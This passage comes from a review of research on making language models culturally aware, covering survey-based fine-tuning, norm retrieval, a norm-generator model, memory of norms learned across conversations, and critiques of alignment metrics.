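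Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 separately for nine cultures, at about $6 each. On average, these models scored 8.1% higher than GPT-3.5 at tasks such as detecting hate speech, offensive language and spam. A single model trained on all nine cultures gained only about 4%. Performance improved as the number of generated questions rose to 500, but declined at 1,000. The researchers suggest overfitting, which is plausible because rewording a question adds no information about the culture.

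It is less clear that the models had learned values. Li and colleagues observed that GPT-3.5 often gave a neutral reply or said it needed more context, while the fine-tuned models gave clear opinions. On tests that require a yes or no answer, the fine-tuned models could have scored better partly because they gave a definite answer more often.

### Mining norms from 65 answers

Instead of rewording the questions, a developer can ask a model to interpret the answers. Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, call their version Cultural Norm-based Cultural Alignment (CNCA). They used reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. For each of 18 countries they took five questions on each of 13 WVS topics, or 65 in all, and kept the rest of the 261 questions for testing. They compared three ways of producing norms:

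1. **Topic only.** The model receives a country and a topic, such as religious values, and writes norms from what it already knows.
2. **Topic and top answers.** The model also receives the five questions with the most common answer to each. It writes a specific norm for each question, then combines them into a general one.
3. **Topic and ranked answers.** This works in the same way, except that the model sees all the options in order of popularity.

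Wang and colleagues then put the norms into the prompt, told the model to answer as a real person from the country, and scored its answers to the test questions out of 100. For comparison, they also gave the model the survey answers as examples, without turning them into norms.

| Added to the prompt | 7B model | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.22 | 64.13 | 65.55 |
| Survey answers as examples | 60.38 | 62.05 | 67.21 |
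| Norms from the topic only | 61.19 | 64.77 | 66.40 |
| Norms from top answers | 61.66 | 65.80 | 68.24 |
| Norms from ranked answers | 61.11 | 64.12 | 65.94 |

Norms from the top answers worked best for all three models and raised the 14B model's score by 2.69 points. The plain survey answers alone gave more than half of that improvement, and writing them up as norms added about one point. The plain answers lowered the scores of the two smaller models, so the norms were more useful by comparison. Ranked answers raised the 14B model's score by only 0.39 points and slightly lowered the scores of the other two.

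Wang and colleagues also used the norms to train the 14B model to answer without them in the prompt. They gave the model the training questions and the norms, and had it generate reasoning until it reached the country's answer. They then removed the norms and fine-tuned the model on the questions, reasoning and answers, which raised its score to 66.73. Further training with DPO on correct and incorrect responses raised it to 66.90. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers reached 65.99, and fine-tuning on reasoning generated without norms reached 66.20.

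Training on the norms therefore helped, but less than putting them in the prompt, and slightly less than putting the plain survey answers in the prompt. The DPO model also scored highest on CDEval, a separate test based on Hofstede's six dimensions, with an average of 60.52 across four countries. The version without DPO scored just below the one trained on reasoning without norms.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models make better use of norms, but their comparison supports this only weakly. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, gained 2.30 points from the norms, not far below the reasoning model's 2.69. Its final score of 68.86 was also higher.

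### How the alignment score works

The score compares the model's answers with the most common answer in the country. If *a* stands for the number of the country's answer to a question and *r* for the model's, then:

score = 100 × (1 − √[(a₁ − r₁)² + (a₂ − r₂)² + …] ÷ D)

D is the largest possible distance. Suppose there are three questions, each with options numbered 1 to 4. The country's answers are 1, 2 and 4, and the model's are 1, 3 and 2. The differences are 0, 1 and 2, their squares add up to 5, and the distance is √5, or about 2.24. Answers at opposite ends of every scale would differ by 3 on each question, so D is √(9 + 9 + 9), or about 5.20. The score is 100 × (1 − 2.24 ÷ 5.20), or about 57.

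The model in this example scored 57 but matched the country on only one question out of three, so the score is not the percentage of questions it got right. With nine four-point questions, a model would score 66.7 if it was one step off on every question, or if it got eight exactly right and chose the opposite extreme on the ninth. The WVS mixes scales of different lengths, so these figures don't carry over exactly to CNCA, but a model that scores in the high sixties can still have many wrong answers.

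The formula also gives considerable credit for answers near the middle of the scale, because they are never very far from any other answer. This matters because *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries sat close together, near the middle of almost every dimension it measured. Its researchers concluded that closeness to the survey was not enough on its own, so they also considered how far a model's answers for each country departed from the model's global average.

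### What the majority answer leaves out

Reducing a country's survey responses to a single answer can hide how divided its people are. Suppose 35% of respondents strongly agree with a statement, 10% agree, 25% disagree and 30% strongly disagree. CNCA would take the most common response, "strongly agree", as the country's answer, although 55% of respondents disagree or strongly disagree. Averaging, which Li and colleagues used for cultures that span two countries, would give 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, a position that no respondent chose.

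Averaging can also combine different countries. CultureLLM averages survey answers from Jordan and Iraq to represent "Arabic" culture, and from Mexico and Argentina, but not Spain, to represent "Spanish" culture.

Turning the answers into sentences loses more information. One of CNCA's specific norms for the United States is that "the majority of Americans believe in life after death". From this and four other specific norms, the model wrote a general norm that begins "Americans hold and express core religious beliefs" and includes Heaven and Hell among them. It omits the word "majority", so readers can't tell that millions of Americans disagree. These are also beliefs rather than norms, since the survey answers don't show whether Americans expect one another to hold them.

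Scoring only the majority answer may also explain why ranked answers hardly helped, since a model that learned how divided a country was would get no credit for it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra information acted as noise, because the top answer is usually the one that matters for alignment. But it matters most because it is the only one scored. The ranking also omitted the percentages, so a split of 51 to 49 looked the same as one of 95 to 5. The result is therefore weak evidence against telling models about disagreement.

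In another example, most Americans surveyed said they would object to having drug addicts as neighbours. The original model, answering as an American, reasoned about compassion and said it would not object. After training with norms and DPO, it referred to American concern for safety and gave the majority's answer. The new answer scores higher because it matches the survey, but it is a doubtful improvement for an assistant talking to an American user, who may be in recovery or have a relative who is.

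Some of this loss is avoidable. Ramezani and Xu trained on individual responses, though they tested against averages and acknowledged that an average reduces a country to a single point. Researchers can also keep respondents separate until the model uses their data, as the retrieval system ValuesRAG does.

### Sensitivity to wording and format

All of these scores depend on the assumption that a model's answer to a survey question reflects something stable about the model. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested that assumption on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the models 180 opinion questions and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the average response by more than the standard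 deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Asking models to represent a country did not solve the problem. With one published prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. On average, another country's answers would therefore have been a better guide to a country's opinions than a model's.

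Khan and colleagues also showed that a single design choice can create a finding. Other researchers had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o showed preferences when Khan and colleagues forced it to choose between countries, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time.

This is a serious problem for CNCA, whose test prompt asks the model to answer as "a real person" from the country and to return only the number of an option. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment three times and found the 14B model's improvement statistically significant. Repeating a prompt checks for random variation, but not whether the improvement would hold if the options were reordered. However, CNCA's methods used much the same question format, so format alone is unlikely to explain why one did better than another.

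Khan and colleagues say that their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid, and that stability may hold in particular circumstances. They recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and have others try to overturn the results. Some of their data is also encouraging for explicit knowledge. When they used software to build an optimised prompt that included examples of people's answers, the ratio fell from 6.14 to 1.94. The models were still further from people than people were from one another, but including real survey answers seems to have helped a good deal.

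The other reply is that the evidence concerns models' answers, while the knowledge comes from people. If 89% of Americans say that family is very important to them, that remains true however GPT-4o answers the question. People's answers also depend on wording and format, but a survey can limit this problem by asking everyone the same thing. The objection therefore weakens the alignment score more than it weakens the WVS as a source of knowledge.

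### Whether survey data blurs cultures

Another objection is that survey answers, even if accurate, may not teach a model to tell cultures apart. *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed CultureLLM's method and trained a separate adapter for each of ten cultures. It then tested every adapter on every culture's texts, which people had labelled as offensive or inoffensive. If the training worked as intended, the Korean adapter, for example, should do best on Korean texts.

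Their measure, C-DIST, divides the score of a culture's own adapter by the best score any adapter achieved on that culture's texts, then averages these ratios across cultures. If the Korean adapter scored 30 on Korean texts and the best adapter scored 40, Korea would contribute 0.75. The table shows results for three models trained on the WVS, on Wikipedia articles about each culture, on NormAd (a collection of norms illustrated by everyday situations), and on combinations of these.

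| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WVS | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Wikipedia | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| NormAd | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| WVS and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| WVS and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Llama's adapters trained on the WVS alone reached on average only 76% of the best score for their own cultures. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey data homogenises cultures, and add that training on it did not reliably improve task performance.

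The measure doesn't quite support the first conclusion. Ten identical adapters would all get the same score on each culture's texts, so C-DIST would be a perfect 1. A low value shows that another culture's adapter often did better than that culture's own. This means the adapters failed to match their cultures, but it doesn't prove that the cultures have merged. For the same reason, Qwen's 0.92 could mean that its adapters suited their cultures or that they barely differed.

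The test may also be hard to pass using survey data, because a country's views on family and religion give only indirect guidance on which social media posts its people find offensive. Li and colleagues defend the link by citing research on the consistency between attitudes and behaviour, whereas Adilazuarda and colleagues cite research on the gaps between them. Both cite the same 1981 chapter by the psychologists Russell Fazio and Mark Zanna.

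Adding situations looks like the most promising remedy. The WVS with NormAd was the only combination that beat the WVS alone on C-DIST for all three models, though by only 0.02 for Gemma and Qwen. But adding Wikipedia as well returned Llama to 0.76 and left the other two below their survey-only scores.

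## Supplying the relevant norms when the model answers

A developer with a large norm bank still has to work out which norms apply to a given request. Suppose the bank has a record about clocks being unlucky gifts in China. The engineer in Shanghai asks about a small present and never mentions clocks. A search for records similar to her request could easily miss the clock record and return one about housewarming parties in Korea instead.

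The relevant norm often concerns something the request doesn't mention. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who asks for sunscreen advice in a place where people also have expectations about clothing. Finding the right topic isn't always enough, because a norm can depend on who is acting and when. In NormBank, for example, a waiter may drink soda but not while working. Developers can let the model that answers choose the norm, use a search system to find it, or train a second model to select it.

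### Prompts that contain no norms

The easiest method is to tell the model whose perspective to take and rely on the cultural knowledge it already has. In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) prompted models to answer as a person of a given nationality, which brought the answers of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o closer to national survey data.

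*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) introduces a more elaborate version called anthropological prompting. It is modelled on fieldwork, in which an anthropologist spends a long time among the people under study. Before answering, the model has to consider the "emic" view (how insiders understand the matter) and the "etic" view (how an outsider would describe it). It must also consider the person's economic background, values and experiences, and the time and place.

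The researchers described real Egyptian respondents to GPT-3.5 by region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and had it answer 30 WVS questions in their place. They left out cases where an Egyptian and an otherwise matching American had given the same answer, so a model could not score well just by knowing widely shared opinions. GPT-3.5 gave the respondent's exact answer 24.4% of the time with the plain description and 28.4% of the time with the anthropological prompt, which also made its accuracy more even across social classes and levels of education. The plain prompt had an advantage, because the researchers used the most common of five answers from it but only one answer from the anthropological prompt.

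However, asking the plain questions in Arabic instead of English raised GPT-3.5's exact matches by about five points in the same study. The long instruction was therefore no more useful than a change of language. Neither adds cultural knowledge, so both can only help a model use what it has already learned. If a model has never learned that a clock can be a bad gift, telling it to consider emic perspectives will not supply that knowledge.

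Three of the four researchers behind the prompt later co-wrote *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi and colleagues), which criticises cultural tests for treating countries as cultures. The Egyptian descriptions partly avoid this problem because they vary by city and class. But the result comes from one old model and one country.

### Retrieving the values of similar people

Seo, Yuan and Bu (2025), in *ValuesRAG*, went back to the survey data and kept its respondents separate. Their system works as follows:

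1. A language model summarises each of the 97,221 WVS respondents' answers, topic by topic, and then combines the summaries into one paragraph about that person's values.
2. The model writes a second paragraph about the person's demographics, such as age, country, religion and education.
3. When the system has to answer for a new person, it compares that person's demographics with those of all the respondents and picks the 100 closest.
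4. A second model ranks these 100 more carefully and keeps three.
5. The responder reads the three value profiles, decides which person is most like the new one, and infers an answer.

Seo and colleagues tested this on six other surveys, covering Europe, the United States, China, India, Latin America and Africa. They reduced every answer to agreement or disagreement, so random guessing would score about 50%.

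| Given to the model | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Five example answers | 51.2 | 51.5 |
| The person's demographics | 57.6 | 56.5 |
| Demographics and examples | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| Demographics and three value profiles | 62.0 | 59.8 |

Adding the profiles improved results by three to four points over demographics alone. A single profile gave GPT-4o mini most of that improvement (60.8%). Ten profiles did slightly worse than one, probably because the later ones were less relevant.

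Another of their results suggests a limit to this approach. They gave GPT-4o mini a summary of a WVS respondent's values and asked it to predict that person's answers to held-out questions. It got 68.9% right, compared with 67.5% from demographics alone. Either people's opinions are hard to predict from their other opinions, or a one-paragraph summary loses the details that would help.

One of the worked cases points to the second explanation. The question is whether premarital sex is wrong, and the person is a 63-year-old married Protestant man in the United States. The system finds two men of about his age and religion. In Seo and colleagues' condensed versions, one profile lists progressive politics and civil rights and the other lists moderation and tolerance, but neither mentions sex. The search selects profiles by how similar the people are, without using the question, so the profiles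 may not be relevant to it. An assistant would also need to know a user's age, religion and income to run the search, and would then be guessing the user's opinions from them.

### Retrieving facts from text or from a graph

Retrieval is easier when a document contains the answer, as it does in LatamQA, a multiple-choice test with questions drawn from Spanish Wikipedia articles about Latin American music, food, crafts and other subjects. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) uses LatamQA to compare retrieval from the articles with retrieval from a knowledge graph.

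For text retrieval, they cut 5,848 articles into passages and gave the responder, a model with 3 billion parameters, the five passages closest to the question. For the graph, another model turned the same articles into about 135,000 triples. The simplest graph method gave the responder the closest triples as text. A more complex method, G-Retriever, selected a connected part of the graph and used a small trained network to compress it into a vector, which it placed in front of the prompt.

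| Given to the responder | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The question only | 60.2 |
| Part of the graph, as text | 73.1 |
| The closest triples, as text | 75.6 |
| Part of the graph, as text and a trained vector | 89.7 |
| The same, from a graph built with hints from the test | 91.4 |
| Passages from the articles | 93.4 |

By these figures, G-Retriever removed 74% of the base model's errors (the abstract gives 72%), or 78% with the graph built for the test. Text retrieval removed 83%. The graph did better on food (93.0% against 87.4%) and added an average of 875 tokens (word fragments) to the prompt, compared with 2,814 for text retrieval. That makes each answer cheaper, although building the graph cost about €72 and the network needed separate training.

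The comparison favours the graph method, because Poulenard and colleagues trained G-Retriever's network on other questions from LatamQA, while text retrieval had no such training. Without the trained vector, the same part of the graph scored only 73.1%, so much of the method's success came from training on similar questions. Poulenard and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to information that the triples leave out, which is consistent with the improvement they got when they steered extraction towards the test.

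For a developer with good documents and room in the prompt, plain text retrieval is the better choice. But LatamQA's questions are about facts, and each comes from an article that answers it. Few requests involving etiquette have a matching article, and a search may return a norm on the right subject but for the wrong country or occasion.

### A second model that states the norm

NORMCRAFT replaces the search with a model trained to infer norms. This "norm generator" reads the request and writes the norms that apply, and a separate responder uses them to write the answer. Developers can use the same generator with different responders without retraining any of them.

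Zhang and colleagues began with written norms from PACT, a dataset that builds on two earlier norm collections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each norm into short scenarios of up to three types. The person has not yet acted in a prospective scenario, has followed the norm in an adherence scenario, and has broken it in a violation scenario. In one prospective example, a visitor in Israel notices a pile of shoes by a friend's door and pauses. The generator has to produce the norm that removing one's shoes before entering a home is respectful. In an adherence version, the visitor would take their shoes off, and in a violation version they would walk in without removing them.

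The variety is meant to stop the generator from treating whatever people do in a scenario as the local custom. That shortcut would work if everyone in the training data followed the norms, but it fails when someone violates them. Most violation examples also require the generator to state which part of the behaviour conflicts with the norm and the reason for the practice, if the source gives one.

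The training set has 1,290 examples: 340 prospective, 340 adherence and 610 violation. They cover 610 norms from 124 countries and regions, and 340 of the norms appear in all three types. No example contains a finished answer to a user. Zhang and colleagues used the set to train a LoRA adapter for Qwen3.5-9B, which took about 37 minutes on one GPU.

For each request, the generator writes up to three statements and must not answer the request itself. In one group of test questions, if the request doesn't name a country, the generator must give two or three norms from different places and present each as a possibility, not as a fact about the user. The responder then receives the request and the statements, with a warning that the statements may be incomplete or wrong.

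### Coverage and Faithfulness

To score an answer, a model judge lists the claims it makes about norms and checks each one against a reference norm from the test. If response *i* makes *nᵢ* such claims, *mᵢ* of them match the reference, and there are *N* responses:

Coverage = (number of responses with mᵢ > 0) ÷ N

Faithfulness = [m₁ ÷ max(n₁, 1) + m₂ ÷ max(n₂, 1) + …] ÷ N

The "max" prevents division by zero when a response makes no claims. Such a response scores zero on both measures. Suppose the first of three responses makes four claims and two match, the second makes two and neither matches, and the third makes one, which matches. Two of the three responses have at least one match, so Coverage is 67%. The shares of matching claims are 0.5, 0 and 1, so Faithfulness is 1.5 ÷ 3, or 50%.

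Coverage is lenient, because one matching claim is enough even if the others are wrong. Faithfulness is stricter, but it can penalise good answers: a response that mentions the reference norm and another genuine norm gets only half marks, because the judge counts any claim outside the reference as a failure to match. An answer that follows the norm without mentioning it, such as a suitably deferential message to the colleague in Shanghai, scores zero on both measures.

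### Where the improvement comes from

The main tests used SafeWorld (a benchmark of requests that touch on cultural norms) and questions based on CultureBank. Qwen3.5-4B generated the responses. All figures are percentages.

| Method | SafeWorld Coverage | SafeWorld Faithfulness | CultureBank Coverage | CultureBank Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responder alone | 52.4 | 31.7 | 81.3 | 17.2 |
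| Keyword retrieval | 50.9 | 30.8 | 45.3 | 13.5 |
| Responder reasons first | 57.6 | 37.7 | 77.1 | 19.7 |
| Fine-tuned responder | 58.8 | 39.1 | 78.7 | 34.9 |
| Untrained generator | 72.7 | 43.4 | 67.7 | 18.6 |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 | 74.9 | 23.7 |
| NORMCRAFT | 76.8 | 53.2 | 81.6 | 28.1 |

Keyword retrieval gave the responder the three closest statements from the generator's training data, which lowered all four scores. A search by meaning did no better on SafeWorld, with Coverage of 49.1%. These results show that NORMCRAFT does more than repeat its training norms. They are weaker evidence against retrieval in general, because the search covered only 2,016 statements and the right norm was probably often missing.

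Fine-tuning the responder on the same scenarios, with model answers, raised SafeWorld Coverage to only 58.8%. It gave the best Faithfulness on CultureBank, but it lowered accuracy on SOCIAL, a multiple-choice test of social knowledge, from 94.0% to 83.5%, mostly because the responder no longer answered in the right format. With NORMCRAFT, which leaves the responder unchanged, SOCIAL accuracy rose to 97.7%.

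Most of the improvement on SafeWorld came from having a separate step rather than from training the generator. The untrained generator raised Coverage by 20 points, and training added another four points to Coverage and almost ten to Faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues also used an untrained copy of the responder as the generator, and Coverage reached 75.4%. The model could evidently produce many of the norms but did not mention them until it was prompted for them directly. This matches what Miao and colleagues found about units of measurement, and extends it to at least some matters of etiquette.

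Some of that jump may come from a hint that the unaided responder didn't get. For 407 of the 483 SafeWorld requests, the generator's instructions referred to a violated norm, indicating that something was wrong. The hint doesn't affect the comparison between trained and untrained generators, because both had the same instructions.

NORMCRAFT helped less on CultureBank, where coverage was almost the same with or without it. Part of the reason may be that Zhang and colleagues gave a score of zero whenever the generator's output was unusable, whereas on SafeWorld they let the responder answer alone.

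### Larger responders and a human check

The trained generator improved SafeWorld scores for all fourteen responders that Zhang and colleagues tried, but it generally helped the larger ones less. Within the Qwen3.5 family, Coverage rose by 36.4 points for the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) and by 13.5 for the largest (27 billion). The smallest model's Coverage reached 65.6% with the generator, about the same as the largest model's without it, but the generator was more than ten times the smallest model's size. On SOCIAL, the largest model's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.9%.

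None of the responders was nearly as capable as today's leading models, which may need the help even less. Some of those models were already strong generators without special training. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the generator, Coverage was 84.3%, well above NORMCRAFT's, though Faithfulness was lower at 49.4%.

All these scores depend on the judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, so two people checked 200 answers to 50 SafeWorld scenarios without knowing which system had produced them.

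| Method | Coverage, human score | Faithfulness, human score |
|---|---|---|
| Responder alone | 51.0 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuned responder | 55.0 | 36.5 |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 75.0 | 47.6 |
| NORMCRAFT | 73.0 | 45.8 |

The human raters agreed with the judge that NORMCRAFT was much better than the responder alone, but they scored the untrained generator with three examples slightly higher than NORMCRAFT. The 95% interval for the difference in Coverage runs from 14 points in that generator's favour to 10 points in NORMCRAFT's, so the training may have some benefit that 50 scenarios were too few to detect. The judge's scores did show a small benefit across all 483 scenarios. But a developer could get most of the improvement by writing a good prompt for a second call to an ordinary model.

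### Learning norms from repeated encounters

All these methods depend on norms that someone wrote down or a model absorbed from text. People also learn norms by making mistakes and noticing how others react. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) tested whether models could learn in a similar way.

They built 1,264 scenarios set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each, a "learner" model pursues a goal in conversation with a character played by a larger model. The character knows the relevant norms but must not reveal them, and it refuses the request unless the learner observes every one. In one scenario, the learner wants a freight contract from Stacey Wilson, a logistics director in New Zealand. She is relaxed and friendly, but she expects plain figures and will not accept changes to the terms once they are agreed.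 If the learner takes her manner as permission to be vague, she refuses the contract without explaining why.

After a conversation of at most four turns, a judge with a list of the norms scores the learner's reputation as 1 if it observed them all, 0 if it missed some, and −1 if it violated any. An average of 0.34 therefore means that the share of conversations scored 1 exceeded the share scored −1 by 34 percentage points.

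Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of memory. In the first, the learner updates its notes at every turn to record what the character believes and wants. In the second, the learner reviews the transcript and its own reputation after the conversation ends, then writes general norms for next time. Before each new conversation, it retrieves its notes from the two most similar earlier ones. Six small models each went through 250 scenarios three times, and the memory figures below average the second and third rounds.

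| Learner | No memory | Notes at every turn | Norms after each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemma4-E2B | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

Writing norms after each conversation worked best for every model. The researchers suggest that updating them at every turn amplifies noise, such as a passing remark that reveals little about the culture. Most of the improvement came by the second round, and a third round did not reliably add more.

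The learner always retrieved its notes on the same scenario, so it may have improved only because those notes recorded how that conversation went. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested two of the models on unseen scenarios. The norms raised Gemma4-E4B's score by 0.12 and Qwen3-8B's by 0.06, so some of the learning transferred, though Qwen did not improve in the Saudi scenarios. A small experiment with 15 scenarios used invented norms that Gemma could not have recalled from its training text, such as showing special respect to children instead of elders. Gemma's score rose from −0.42 to −0.03.

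Larger and smaller models in the Gemma and Qwen families inferred norms about equally close to the true ones, but the larger Gemma model had much better conversations. Liu and colleagues conclude that small models have more trouble using norms than inferring them, which agrees with the evidence from question answering. However, they measured closeness by the similarity of sentence embeddings, which can be high for two norms that share only a topic.

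The design's main weakness is that the learner gets unusually clear feedback. Real people rarely withhold agreement until a visitor has satisfied every item on a list, and they don't score the visitor afterwards. Another weakness is that the characters are a model's portrayal of a culture, which can include stereotypes. Evaluators from the five cultures found 96 of 100 sampled scenarios plausible but only 90 free of stereotypes, and most of the problems involved Japanese women.

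### How a bad norm reaches the answer

If the generator writes that junior staff in China do not turn down invitations from senior colleagues, the responder may urge the engineer to attend, or draft an apology so abject that it embarrasses both her and her colleague. The warning that the background may be wrong does not help the responder judge this particular statement. NORMCRAFT provides no measure of confidence in each norm and no procedure for handling norms that conflict. The small responders that gain most from its advice are probably also the least able to recognise bad advice.

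The training examples encourage some of this overconfidence. The norm about removing shoes in Israel has no qualification, though households surely differ. In another example, a guest in Iran should first decline more food and then accept it, and a single refusal does not convey the guest's real intention. A responder that applied this too broadly could advise a guest who is full to keep eating, or tell a host to ignore a sincere refusal. Zhang and colleagues checked that each example matched its source norm, but they did not check the norm itself, and they used the same family of models to write and review the examples.

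The scores may miss such errors, since an answer that repeats an overly broad reference norm counts as correct. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the references can omit valid alternatives and that advice can match them and still be wrong for a particular person.

An overbroad norm can persist once it is stored in memory. Liu and colleagues instructed the learner to record abstract rules that would carry over to other situations. In one Japanese scenario, the true norm was that the host commonly gives a short welcome speech before business begins. The learner concluded that respect for the host's pace takes priority over taking the initiative. That is reasonable advice for this meeting, but it could make the learner needlessly passive in the next one. The learner can revise its norms after later conversations, but the system never deletes any, and when a character refuses without explanation,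 the learner has little to help it find the faulty norm.

An advantage of written norms is that people can read and correct them before they do harm. Zhang and colleagues recommend that applications let users explain their circumstances, dispute a norm and decline advice based on it. The engineer could do this only if the application showed her the norm along with the draft message.

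## Training cultural knowledge into the model

Written norms take up room in every prompt, and they help only if the system finds the right ones. Developers can instead train the knowledge into the model's parameters. The model then needs no norm bank or search, but nobody can check what it has learned by reading its parameters.

Some developers train a model on cultural text or simulated conversations. Others train a separate adapter or small model for each culture, or redesign the network so that one part handles culture.

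### Training on cultural text

COMET generates everyday inferences, such as what someone needs before an action or how others will react to it. It learned from inferences written by North American crowd workers, and it took "PersonX eats a dutch baby" literally, although a Dutch baby is a kind of pancake. For *GD-COMET*, Bhatia and Shwartz (2023) added cultural knowledge before this training. They first trained the underlying language model, BART, to fill in gaps and restore sentence order in text made up of 770,000 sentences from CANDLE, the collection of web statements about cultures. They then trained it on the ATOMIC graph of everyday cause and effect, as COMET's developers had done.

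Two graduate students from each of five countries rated the inferences from 0 to 3. The average for cultural relevance rose from 2.32 to 2.62 for India and from 1.93 to 2.13 for South Korea. Bhatia and Shwartz also supplied inferences to a model that answers questions about film scenes from around the world. Its accuracy was 58.6% without inferences, 59.6% with those from COMET and 63.5% with those from GD-COMET. Accuracy fell to 52.7% with inferences from BART trained only on the CANDLE sentences, so evidently BART had to be trained to draw inferences as well as on the cultural facts.

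Some of the improvement may have little to do with unfamiliar cultures, because GD-COMET also beat COMET by three points on Western scenes. Bhatia and Shwartz acknowledge that their data covers which things exist in a culture but not how people there interpret them.

### Training on simulated conversations

Conversations can show how people explain and act on their beliefs. *CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) generates them by having GPT-3.5 play both Lily, an English speaker, and a "delegate" from another culture, such as Abdul. The two discuss a survey question, for example whether making one's parents proud is a main goal in life. The prompt gives the delegate the survey answer for that culture, because without it Abdul contradicted what Arab respondents had said. GPT-4 then extracts the delegate's opinions, and a filter removes those that are irrelevant, contradict the survey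 or repeat one another.

Li and colleagues turned 4,100 survey questions into 41,000 training examples and used them to fine-tune GPT-3.5 for eight cultures. The resulting models were better than GPT-4 at detecting hate speech, spam and similar content for five of the eight cultures. Fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5's score on Chinese texts from 0.448 to 0.692, but on Portuguese texts only from 0.593 to 0.603.

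Abdul's answer comes from the survey, but GPT-3.5 invented his reasons, so the training data contains evidence of what people think but not of why they think it. The dialogues still seem to help, since fine-tuning on them worked better than fine-tuning on lists of reasons that GPT-4 wrote directly.

Li and colleagues also had 24 people learn about a culture by talking to either one of these models or GPT-4, then take a test based on Hofstede's survey. Those who used the specialised models came closer to the national scores and were more satisfied. Many complained that GPT-4 was vague, while the specialised models gave clear opinions. But a model that always voices the majority view prepares people better for a test on national averages than for meeting people who disagree with the majority.

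Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, trained models on simulated conversations that contained no survey answers. They drew on a theory from psychology and anthropology that people acquire culture by imitating others, receiving instruction and working out what others intend. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played both characters in everyday scenes set in Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico. GPT-4 filtered the results, leaving 509 conversations. A model then labelled the intention behind each turn, and smaller models learned to continue the conversations and state the intentions.

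The labels can overstate the role of cultural norms in a scene. In one scene, a security guard in a Chinese shopping mall directs a tourist to the toilet, then offers to escort him there. The label attributes the offer to the respect that Chinese custom requires towards an older person, although the guard is 35 and the tourist is only 45.

Liu and colleagues tested the models on 44 questions from the WVS, asking them to answer as each of 1,000 real respondents per country. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the respondent's own. The second measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares how the answers are spread across the options. If *P* is the share of the model's answers that fall on an option and *Q* is the share of respondents who chose it, the divergence for one question is:

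divergence = sum over all options of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. If respondents split evenly between two options and the model chooses the first 90% of the time, it is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. This measure penalises a model that understates disagreement among respondents, whereas the score used for CNCA does not, because it compares the model only with the most common answer.

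| Training given to Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy (%) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 0.601 |
| Conversations and intentions | 39.7 | 0.511 |
| Conversations only | 34.5 | 0.570 |
| Intentions only | 31.2 | 0.604 |
| Conversations about maths problems | 32.6 | 0.582 |
| Factual conversations from Wikipedia | 32.4 | 0.601 |
| Role-played talk about dishes, festivals and so on | 31.5 | 0.613 |

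Training on cultural facts alone did not bring the model's answers closer to the survey responses. This suggests that a model can learn a lot about a country's food and festivals without getting better at representing its people's opinions. The survey measures values, so the result doesn't show that cultural facts are useless.

The benefit of the full method varied greatly between models. Mistral-7B gained one point of accuracy, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 44.1% to 43.4%. Qwen was still more accurate than Llama was after training, so the method may mostly help models that start out badly aligned. The test was also not fully independent of the training data, because the prompts that produced the conversations described each country using the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which summarises WVS results.

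In a small human check, annotators accepted 92% of the culture-specific intentions for Japan but only 61% for Germany. Some annotators also disagreed sharply about the same material, with one calling it excellent and another calling it impossible for the culture.

### A separate adapter for each culture

When a single model learns from several cultures, its training examples may conflict. The "OK" hand sign means "fine" in the United States but is offensive in Turkey, so training on Turkish examples can worsen the model's answers about America, a problem called cross-culture interference. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, try to prevent it by giving each culture its own adapter.

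They also address the gap between broad values, such as the importance of family, and specific tasks, such as detecting abusive posts. Their system, CultureManager, therefore creates training data for the task itself:

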